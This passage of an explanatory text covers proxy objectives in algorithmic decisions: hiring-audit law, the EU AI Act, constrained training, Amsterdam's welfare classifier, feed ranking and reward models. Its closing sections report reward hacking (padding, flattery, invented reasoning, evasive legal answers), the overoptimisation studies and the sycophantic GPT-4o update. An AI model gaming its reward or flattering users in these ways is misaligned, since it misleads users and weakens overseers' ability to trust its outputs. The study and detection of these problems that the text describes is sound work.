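Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing 116 audits published up to November 2024. About 2% of the 500 largest American companies had published one. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, so the law did reveal some disparities. But an employer could rely on data pooled from other companies, and readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer. Some audits used artificial test data, and in at least one case the auditor had generated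 applicants' scores with a random number function.

Many of the ratios were uncertain because, in 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose that, in addition to the 200 applicants above, there were 30 whose sex was unknown. If all 30 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40 ÷ 130 = 31% to 70 ÷ 130 = 54%, and their impact ratio anywhere from 0.62 to 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar ranges for the published audits and found that, in the worst case for each group, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

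The law also doesn't say what auditors must be allowed to see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules largely leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. If the employer provides only summary figures, the auditor can calculate impact ratios but can't compare the scores with later performance.

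Enforcement has been weak. A state comptroller's audit in December 2025 called it "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies reviewed, the city had flagged one problem and the state's auditors found at least 17, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026). Employers also have wide freedom to decide whether their tools fall under the law, so the small number of published audits does not prove that other employers broke it.

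WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city agency responsible for the hiring law has since become more aggressive in general, with more money and staff. Stricter enforcement of the law would produce more impact ratios, but it would not make auditors examine the classifier's target.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering the choice of target. For high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, the Act as adopted in 2024 requires developers to state what they assume their data measure and to examine the data for possible biases. Their technical documentation must explain what the system is designed to optimise. Before they put the system on the market, they must also check that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. For most of the listed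 uses, they can do this themselves.

Public bodies and some private firms must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. Ragnedda and Ruiu explain that this assessment covers the context of use, the groups affected, the risks, and the arrangements for reducing and remedying harm. The Act encourages organisations to involve affected groups where appropriate, but doesn't always require it.

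Under these duties, the call centre's supplier would have to document that its classifier predicts punctuality. An auditor could then see the actual target, but the Act does not specifically require anyone to compare the scores with an independent measure of good work. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

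### Can a narrow audit do any good?

Ragnedda and Ruiu object that an audit may "certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation" if it begins after an institution has chosen its objective. They want auditors to establish who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, who controls the system, who gains from it, who bears its errors, and how people can challenge a decision. They also want affected communities to influence the objective before deployment.

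Such an audit would require someone at the call centre to justify using punctuality as a measure of good work. But writing down a proxy does not always expose its faults. The developers of the care-management algorithm could have given sensible reasons for predicting cost, and only a comparison with patients' health showed the harm. A review of the objective therefore needs measurements as well as documents and consultation.

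A narrow audit has practical advantages. An auditor can calculate selection rates without first settling what makes a good employee, and fixed criteria make it easier to compare employers. Fixed criteria also leave auditors less room to invent favourable verdicts. Gerchick and colleagues mention an auditor that said tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

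Even simple criteria can leave room for interpretation. The city's law defines the impact ratio by comparison with the group that has the highest selection rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

Auditors can also check more than a narrow rule requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits under the New York law that examine an employer's governance and risk assessment as well as its selection rates. It treats governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for comparing the rates rigorously.

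A law could add the target in a similar way, by requiring employers to publish the label and the difference in job performance between high and low scorers among the people they hired. The call centre would then have had to report its 5-point difference, and managers and applicants would have learned from it that the score was a poor guide to job performance. A small employer that hired too few people for a reliable figure could pool its results with those of other employers, but the auditor would then have to show how much of the data came from that employer and whether the jobs were similar.

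## Adding constraints to the training objective

New York's hiring law requires employers to publish selection rates for tools they already use. A developer can act earlier by training a classifier to keep such rates within a limit. Training then minimises a loss only among models that satisfy one or more constraints, which is called constrained optimisation. An organisation can use these constraints to impose parts of its goal that the label leaves out.

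Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) show in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that many such limits can be written as what they call rate constraints, which restrict how often a model gives a positive or negative answer in a chosen set of cases.

| Part of the goal | Example of a limit | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Few unnecessary alerts | An alert for at most 5% of patients without sepsis | Yes |
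| A fixed number of places (coverage) | The model selects 10% of patients | No |
| Similar selection rates | Women's rate is at least 80% of men's | No |
| Similar error rates | The share of sick patients found differs by at most 2 points between groups | Yes |
| Stability between versions (churn) | At most 5% of decisions differ from the old model's | No |

In one test, researchers who mostly worked at Google trained a classifier to discard irrelevant search results. The old version was wrong in 39.7% of test cases. A new version trained without constraints was wrong in only 27.6%, but in the worst of ten regions it got wrong about 37% of the cases the old version had gotten right. To make the new version more stable, the researchers then limited that share to 5% in each region. The constrained model got wrong about 6% of those cases in the worst region, and its overall error rate was 32.4%,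 about 5 points higher than without constraints.

A constraint can also make a model account for more reliable labels than the ones it is trained on. For another Google classifier, the team had a large set of unreliable labels and 1,814 examples that experts had labelled carefully. A model trained on the unreliable labels was wrong on 36% of the expert examples. The team kept the large set for training but required an error rate of at most 33% on the expert examples. Several constrained models met this limit and did about as well on the large set as the unconstrained one.

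### The multiplier as a price

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis and 2,000 without it, and wants false alarms for at most 5% of the 2,000. Model A misses 10 sepsis patients and has a false-alarm rate of 12%. Model B misses 20 and has a rate of 6%. Model C misses 35, but its 4% rate is the only one within the limit.

The general problem is

minimise loss(θ) subject to rᵢ(θ) ≤ cᵢ for every limit i,

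where θ stands for the model's internal numbers, rᵢ is a rate and cᵢ is the most the organisation will accept. The Lagrangian combines the loss and the limits in one expression:

loss(θ) + Σ λᵢ(rᵢ(θ) − cᵢ), with every λᵢ at least 0.

The multipliers λᵢ are set to maximize this expression for each model, and the solution is the model with the smallest maximum. If a model breaks a limit, raising that limit's multiplier makes the expression arbitrarily large, so the model can't be the solution. If a model stays below a limit, the maximizing multiplier is zero, and the limit has no effect.

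For the hospital, the expression is misses + λ(rate − 5). The multiplier λ is the number of missed patients that counts as equal to one percentage point in the false-alarm rate.

| Model | Misses | False-alarm rate | Total at λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 7.5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12% | 10 | 45 | 62.5 | 80 |
| B | 20 | 6% | 20 | 25 | 27.5 | 30 |
| C | 35 | 4% | 35 | 30 | 27.5 | 25 |

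Model A has the lowest total when the penalty weight is below 1.67, model B between 1.67 and 7.5, and model C above 7.5. At 7.5, B and C tie. If the hospital uses each for a random half of its patients, the average false-alarm rate is exactly 5% and the average number of misses is 27.5, compared with 35 for model C alone. For this reason, a solver may return a randomised classifier, which picks one of several models at random for each decision.

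If the hospital raised its false-alarm limit from 5% to 6%, it could use model B for everyone and miss 7.5 fewer patients. The extra percentage point would add 20 false alarms, so keeping the 5% limit means missing one more patient for every 2.7 false alarms avoided. Managers who think a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore prefer the 6% limit. They would reach the same conclusion by setting a threshold based on how bad they consider each error.

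A randomised classifier can give two patients with identical records different decisions, which may seem unfair. Cotter and colleagues add that such classifiers need more memory and are harder to test. In their experiments, the best single model that training produced was often about as good as the randomised one. If the only constraint is a limit on the alert rate, a developer can instead raise a finished model's threshold until it meets the limit. Training with the limit may still help, because the model can learn to do well at that alert rate.

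### Training when a rate has no slope

Developers rarely have three finished models to choose from. They adjust a neural network in small steps, and a false-alarm rate gives the training program no slope to follow, for the same reason that a count of mistakes gives none.

A smooth surrogate for the false-alarm rate has a slope but can misstate the rate. Suppose the alert sounds when a score is above zero, and the surrogate for each healthy patient is 1 plus the score, or zero if that sum is negative. If 4 of 100 healthy patients score 1 and the other 96 score −0.5, the true false-alarm rate is 4%. The surrogate averages 0.56, so a program that limited this average to 0.05 would reject the model even though its true rate is below 5%.

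*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) describes training as a game between two players. One player adjusts the model using the surrogate, because that step needs a slope. The other adjusts the multipliers using the true rates, because that step needs only the current rates, which a computer can count.

Suppose that, in the game with the three hospital models, the program adds half of the excess false-alarm rate to λ after each round. It starts at λ = 0 and picks model A, whose rate is 7 points too high, so λ rises to 3.5. Model B is now the best choice. Its rate is 1 point too high, so λ rises by 0.5 a round until it passes 7.5. The program then picks model C, whose rate is 1 point below the limit, and λ falls again. The program then alternates between B and C, and over many rounds the mixture approaches half of each. Cotter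 and colleagues prove that such a mixture never needs more models than the number of constraints plus one, which is two here. The proof assumes a nearly perfect optimiser at each step, but in practice developers use ordinary gradient training.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) instead turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary weighted classification problems. Each false alarm raises the hospital's rate by 0.05 points and so adds 0.05λ to the Lagrangian. At λ = 7.5, a false alarm counts as 0.375 of a miss. A developer can therefore give each healthy patient a weight of 0.375 and each sepsis patient a weight of 1, train with any software that accepts weights, measure the false-alarm rate, adjust λ and train again. To equalise selection rates between two groups of the same size, the method slightly raises the penalty for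 selecting someone from the group selected too often and lowers it by the same amount for the other group.

In tests on four public datasets, this method reduced most of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger on Dutch census data. Setting separate thresholds for each group also removed disparities, but it sometimes produced more errors and requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, whereas the reductions method needs that information only in training. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) documents a version in the free toolkit AIF360 and points out that two groups can differ by up to twice the bound the user enters, because the bound applies to each group's distance from the overall rate and one group can be above that rate while the other is below it.

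### Constraints or fixed penalties

Many developers choose a fixed λ in advance, add the weighted rate to the loss and train as usual. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes penalties as the default way to enforce constraints in deep learning.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a fixed penalty is the wrong default when a requirement is not negotiable. One reason is that there may be no penalty weight that leads to the right model. Suppose the hospital refuses to randomise and has a model D, with 30 misses and a rate exactly at the 5% limit. D is the best single model that meets the limit, and its total is 30 at every λ. But model B has a lower total whenever λ is below 10, and model C does whenever λ is above 5, so D never has the lowest total.

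Another reason is that finding a suitable penalty weight can take many training runs. A developer knows that the limit is 5%, but not that the matching weight is 7.5. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. Finding an acceptable weight took seven complete training runs. They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried brought the average to the target, but a method that adjusted the weight during training did so over a wide range of settings.

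They also object that a fixed penalty hides decisions. Lowering a penalty from 8 to 6 looks like software tuning, but in the hospital's case it raises the false-alarm rate from 4% to 6%. With a written limit, a manager or regulator can see and dispute an increase from 5% to 6%.

According to *CG4AI* (2026), penalties can't guarantee that a finished model will keep its limits. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* gives an example in which the penalty fell to zero at every point checked while violations remained between those points. But *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) analyses conditions under which well-chosen linear penalties can replace hard limits. In *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026), a penalty that changed during training gave good accuracy and met many of the constraints, on both training data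 and new data, except at extreme settings.

These results are compatible because the dispute is mainly about whether to fix the weight in advance. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only violations. They also accept ordinary penalties for preferences an organisation is willing to trade against accuracy.

### Many proxies, each with its own tolerance

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) proposed replacing the single objective with a large collection of requirements. Each requirement is a proxy made up of a loss, a set of situations in which to measure it, and a tolerance. Once a model is within the tolerance, it gets no credit for improving further on that proxy.

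The main example is a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, people drive a little to the left or right, so a model can lower its average loss by predicting these small differences better. Hazards are rare, so handling them badly raises the average loss only slightly. With separate requirements for ordinary driving and for hazards, better imitation on wide roads can't make up for collisions.

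Their training method, proxy-boosting, gives each requirement a weight, trains a model on the weighted average loss, and tests the model against each requirement on fresh cases. It then raises the weights of the requirements on which the model did worst. Suppose two requirements start with equal weights, and the model exceeds the first tolerance by 0.1 and is within the second by 0.1. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become 55% and 45%. After many rounds, the method returns a randomised mixture of all the models. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the mixture will very probably meet every training requirement, provided that some single model could meet them all by a margin and that each round of training comes close enough to the best possible result.

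The paper also gives a test for requirements not used in training. Suppose an evaluator draws 60 new requirements at random and checks a finished model on 35 fresh cases for each, with losses between 0 and 1. If the model exceeds the tolerance by more than 0.1 on over a tenth of all requirements, it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 60 checks. The guarantee covers only the collection that the evaluator draws from. If that collection has no requirement about cyclists, a model that is dangerous to cyclists can pass. The paper leaves open how to choose a collection that represents what people want, and when success on the training requirements will extend to new ones.

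### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a classifier that both predicted its label and met a fairness requirement. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, which would screen welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year.

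The label was whether an application was "investigation worthy". The city took the labels from 3,400 past investigations and admitted that the labelling was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group that analysed the model with the city's cooperation, found that more than half of the training cases had a positive label. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The training data had a selective labels problem because they covered only people already chosen for investigation.

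The model used 15 inputs, including past benefits and applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual inputs. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

In 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch people, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch people.

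These comparisons use the city's chosen measure, wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in the group. The table shows how much the results depend on the choice of measure.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
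| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Dutch applicants fared worse on the third measure. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others in these data were labelled as worth investigating. Each figure in the second row equals the corresponding figure in the fourth row multiplied by the share of that group labelled as not worth investigating. If that share differs between groups, a model can equalise both rows only if it wrongly flags no one.

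The city responded by reweighting the training data, which corrects the records rather than constraining the model. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants have a positive label. Giving the 40 a weight of 1.25 and the 60 a weight of 0.83 makes each group count as 50 positive cases, and swapping the weights does the same for the negative cases. The procedure doesn't measure how often the finished model wrongly flags each group. Agarwal and colleagues had found that reweighting often left substantial disparities.

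In Amsterdam it appeared to work, since on the test data the model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the third measure had grown. It also found that full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than others, were now at a greater disadvantage.

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a pilot lasting a few months in 2023. According to the city's own description in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee first checked whether each flagged application deserved an investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

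The bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch people more often than others. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed one. The threshold was probably too low, since the model had learned from data in which positive cases were far too common. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but Lighthouse Reports considered the reversed bias harder to explain.

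Chance may account for part of the reversal. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors. The published accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. The city needed that comparison to tell whether the model was fairer than its staff.

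The project team wanted about 12 more months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the project since 2022. It argued that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Loek Berkers, one of the model's developers, pointed out that ending the project was also a choice, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased.

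A constraint would have required the developers to state the largest gap they would accept and to check the trained model against it. It would not have made the labels less subjective. The developers would have enforced it on the earlier applications, where the reweighted model already looked fair, so it might have failed in the pilot too.

### Objections and replies

Cotter and colleagues report several constraints that failed on new data. In one test, a model that predicted whether people had high incomes had to identify high earners in each of four groups at nearly the same rate as high earners overall. It violated this constraint by at most 1.8 points on the training data but by 5.6 points on new data, which was no better than an unconstrained model. The training data included only 345 Black high earners. In another test, a model that matched business listings met all its constraints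 on the training data but violated the worst one by 9 points on new data, compared with 24 points for an unconstrained model.

Cotter and colleagues advise developers to set limits with some slack. With 2,000 healthy patients, a false-alarm rate of 5% has a standard error of about half a point, so the hospital could train to a limit of 4%. With 200 patients, the standard error is 1.5 points, so the hospital would need far more slack. Adjusting the multipliers on separate data can also help. Neither step protects against a change in the people who apply or in how staff judge them.

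A constraint is also a proxy, and a constraint that relies on a faulty label inherits the fault. The programme that ranked groups A and B by cost made no errors against its label, so it would satisfy any requirement for equal error rates on that label. Yet it gave 107 of group B's places to healthier people in group A. A requirement for equal selection rates would have corrected this, but only because the two groups were equally ill. Ramirez and colleagues' argument for written limits partly addresses this problem, because people can check and contest a stated limit and add another when they discover what it missed.

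The most serious objection is that a constraint can harm the people it is meant to protect. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of diabetes screening, which benefits patients whose risk is above about 1.5%. By that rule, doctors would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of each group, they would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would then miss a useful test, and a white patient with a 1.2% risk would have one that does more harm than good. Requiring doctors to miss the same share of diabetes cases in both groups has a similar effect. If the model may not use race, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a screening that would benefit them.

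In 2018, Lydia Liu and colleagues showed that requiring lenders to approve groups at equal rates can lower a disadvantaged group's credit scores over time, because some of the extra borrowers default. Under other conditions, the same rule helps the group. With the lender's figures from earlier, approving someone with a 20% chance of default costs the lender an expected $160 and the borrower an expected $220.

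Some defenders of constraints regard equal treatment as a duty regardless of the results, and may think it wrong to base a medical decision on race even if patients' health suffers somewhat. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider this position defensible but want its supporters to acknowledge the harm to health. The diabetes example also assumes accurate risk estimates and enough tests for everyone. When a label understates one group's needs, as it did when cost of care was the label, a constraint can shift places to people who need them more. When places are scarce, a constraint mostly changes who benefits instead of harming every group.

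Chohlas-Wood and colleagues studied such a case in an imaginary city that pays for rides to court, so that people don't go to jail for missing a hearing. Black residents live further from the court on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the budget to prevent as many missed hearings as possible helps 730 people and gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Splitting the rides equally between Black residents and everyone else helps 710. When the researchers put options like these to 144 Americans, only 19% chose the one that helped the most people. The equal split was the most popular choice, but many respondents wanted Black residents to have more than half of the rides. The survey supports giving up some efficiency for a fairer distribution, but not any one formula. A city considering an equal split could train its system with and without the constraint, then ask residents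 whether they would accept the difference, such as 20 more people in jail.

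## Learning the objective from people's judgements

A city can ask residents about a rule for sharing out rides because there are only a few options. A social media company ranks a great many posts for every user and can't ask about each one, so it infers what people want from what they do. Its ranking system predicts how likely a user is to like, repost or reply to each post, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals go to the top of the feed. Likes and replies are the labels, which stand in for what users value.

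### What people react to and what they want to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) reports a test of this proxy on Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, a browser extension collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, judging the emotions in each one, whether a political tweet attacked the other side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. People choose whom to follow, so the second set helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of those choices.

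Of the political tweets selected by engagement ranking, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards political opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The engagement-ranked feed also left users feeling worse about their opponents. Users rated its tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this feed, so a manager who looked only at time spent would have judged it a success.

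Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, and the feed showed the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one. But hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and fewer tweets came from political opponents.

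The researchers largely fixed this with a small change, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. Hostile content fell sharply, and readers did not get more tweets from their own side. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. A platform could choose from many more, including civil tweets from the other side that users might be glad to see.

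Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with users' values instead of their ratings. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users and asked them how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.150 with the values that made the algorithm more likely to promote those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

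Replies may explain much of this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to showed almost no match, and for Democrats there was a slight mismatch. Only 6.8% of the recorded reactions were replies, but weights that Twitter published in 2023 counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 5% chance of liking post B and a 4% chance of replying to it angrily. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, post A scores 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47 and post B scores 0.05 + 1.08 = 1.13, so the system ranks post B first. If the user replies, the system will predict more replies to similar posts and show more such posts.

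The study did not test whether replies cause the mismatch, and it recorded only 961 reactions from 149 people, which would include about 65 replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a similar explanation from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who said that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait". According to Bier, X then multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for posts by friends, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. If so, the model had been predicting replies well enough, and the fault was in the weight given to replies.

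In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative.

The other experiment ran on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how researchers gave 2,000 American users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The third feed, which the researchers call diversified, gave less prominence to toxic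 posts and very frequent posters, and more to constructive posts. Its users saw less toxic content than users of the engagement-based feed, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more.

William Brady, who led the study, says in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* that the design involves no top-down decision about content. This is true of the limit on frequent posters, but less so of the limit on toxic posts, because somebody has to define toxicity. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to other platforms.

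### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Platforms already collect some direct judgements. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that many of the platforms train models to predict survey answers, such as how interested a user is in a post, and use the predictions in ranking. A reward model is trained on human judgements to score outputs or decisions by how good people find them. Language model developers use reward models to turn a limited number of human judgements into a training signal for millions of answers.

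The developer first collects comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, which is usually easier than giving each answer a mark. The developer then fits a score r for each answer so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two options' scores to predict how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. The chance is 75% if A scores 1.1 higher than B, and 90% if A scores 2.2 higher.

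If 75 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, and both scores start at zero, the predicted chance that someone prefers A is initially 50% and the average log loss is 0.69. Raising A's score and lowering B's reduces the loss until the difference reaches 1.1, where the predicted chance is 75% and the loss is 0.56. Any larger difference increases the loss. In practice, a neural network computes each score from the answer itself, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

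Finally, the developer uses the scores to improve the system. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the training program adjusts the language model itself to produce high-scoring answers more often.

### Using nurses' comparisons to choose patients

The same method can supply a label for an ordinary decision system. The health programme's managers could show nurses pairs of patient files and ask which patient would benefit more from a year of visits. The 1,000 patients form 499,500 pairs, but a model that scores patients by their features can learn from a small share of the pairs.

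Suppose nurses choose patient A over patient B 75% of the time and patient B over patient C 60% of the time. The score differences are 1.1 and 0.4, so the model predicts that nurses will choose A over C 82% of the time. If they choose A only 60% of the time, no single set of scores fits their choices, and the managers should ask whether the nurses are applying different criteria to different pairs.

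The programme could rank patients by these scores or use the scores as labels for a second classifier. For example, nurses could study full files and phone patients before comparing them. A classifier could then learn to predict the scores from the routine data available for everyone. These labels don't depend on hospital records that earlier visits changed, although nurses may have formed their opinions under the old system. The classifier still learns only the nurses' opinion, which the managers could check against the results of a randomised trial of visits.

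Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every patient's score would leave every predicted choice unchanged. The managers can therefore use the scores to choose who gets the 100 places, but not to determine whether the hundredth patient needs a visit. To set a threshold, they would also need nurses to judge some patients individually, for instance by saying whether a visit would be worth its cost.

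The learned objective depends heavily on the question the raters answer. Asking nurses "Who is sicker?" would put frail patients first, even though visits prevented more admissions among the forgetful ones. Nurses also need enough information and time to judge, and they shouldn't see the old risk score, which could sway them. The managers should give some pairs to several nurses to find out how often they disagree.

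### Optimising too hard against the score

A reward model is itself a learned proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the "gold" score. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

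The researchers measured how far optimisation had shifted the language model's answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They wrote d for its square root. The gain in the gold score closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. A larger α means that optimisation helps more at first, and a larger β means that the benefit runs out sooner. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

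| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

In this case, picking the best of 22,000 answers by the proxy score is no better than picking the best of six. By the same measure, a programme that selects the top 100 of 1,000 patients has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3, so it puts fairly little pressure on its score unless clinics learn to write their files in ways that raise it.

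Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Many developers add a penalty for moving far from the original model, but in this experiment the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors alone can't explain the fall in the gold score.

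Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. Making answers longer is a common way to raise a score, but correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much additional comparisons help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In both theory and experiments, the largest achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only 41%. The permitted KL divergence should grow with log M, or by about 2.3 for every tenfold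 increase in comparisons.

The pattern remained when simulated noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted the results almost as well as the square root of log M, so the experiments support diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact square-root curve. Aouad and colleagues also used a model in place of people, and they suggest testing with human preferences next.

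Recent work shows what overoptimised answers look like. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained against a proxy for quality. Its answers became longer, contained more citations and jargon, and avoided taking a position. The score meant to detect this problem also failed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats wordiness, flattery and invented reasoning as complementary ways for a model to raise its proxy score without improving its answers. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on models that handle images as well as text. In some settings, the proxy reward rose throughout training while results on an independent check got steadily worse.

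Developers can look for this divergence by also grading answers with a judge that isn't used in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one language model graded answers against written criteria during training. Three stronger models from different families then graded the same answers against the same criteria, and their unanimous judgements served as a reference. If the training grade rises faster than the reference, the model has learned to score well with its particular grader. The reference can also be wrong, since the three judges agreed with human experts only about as well as experts agree with each other. The comparison also can't reveal faults in the criteria, because all the graders use the same ones.

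### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

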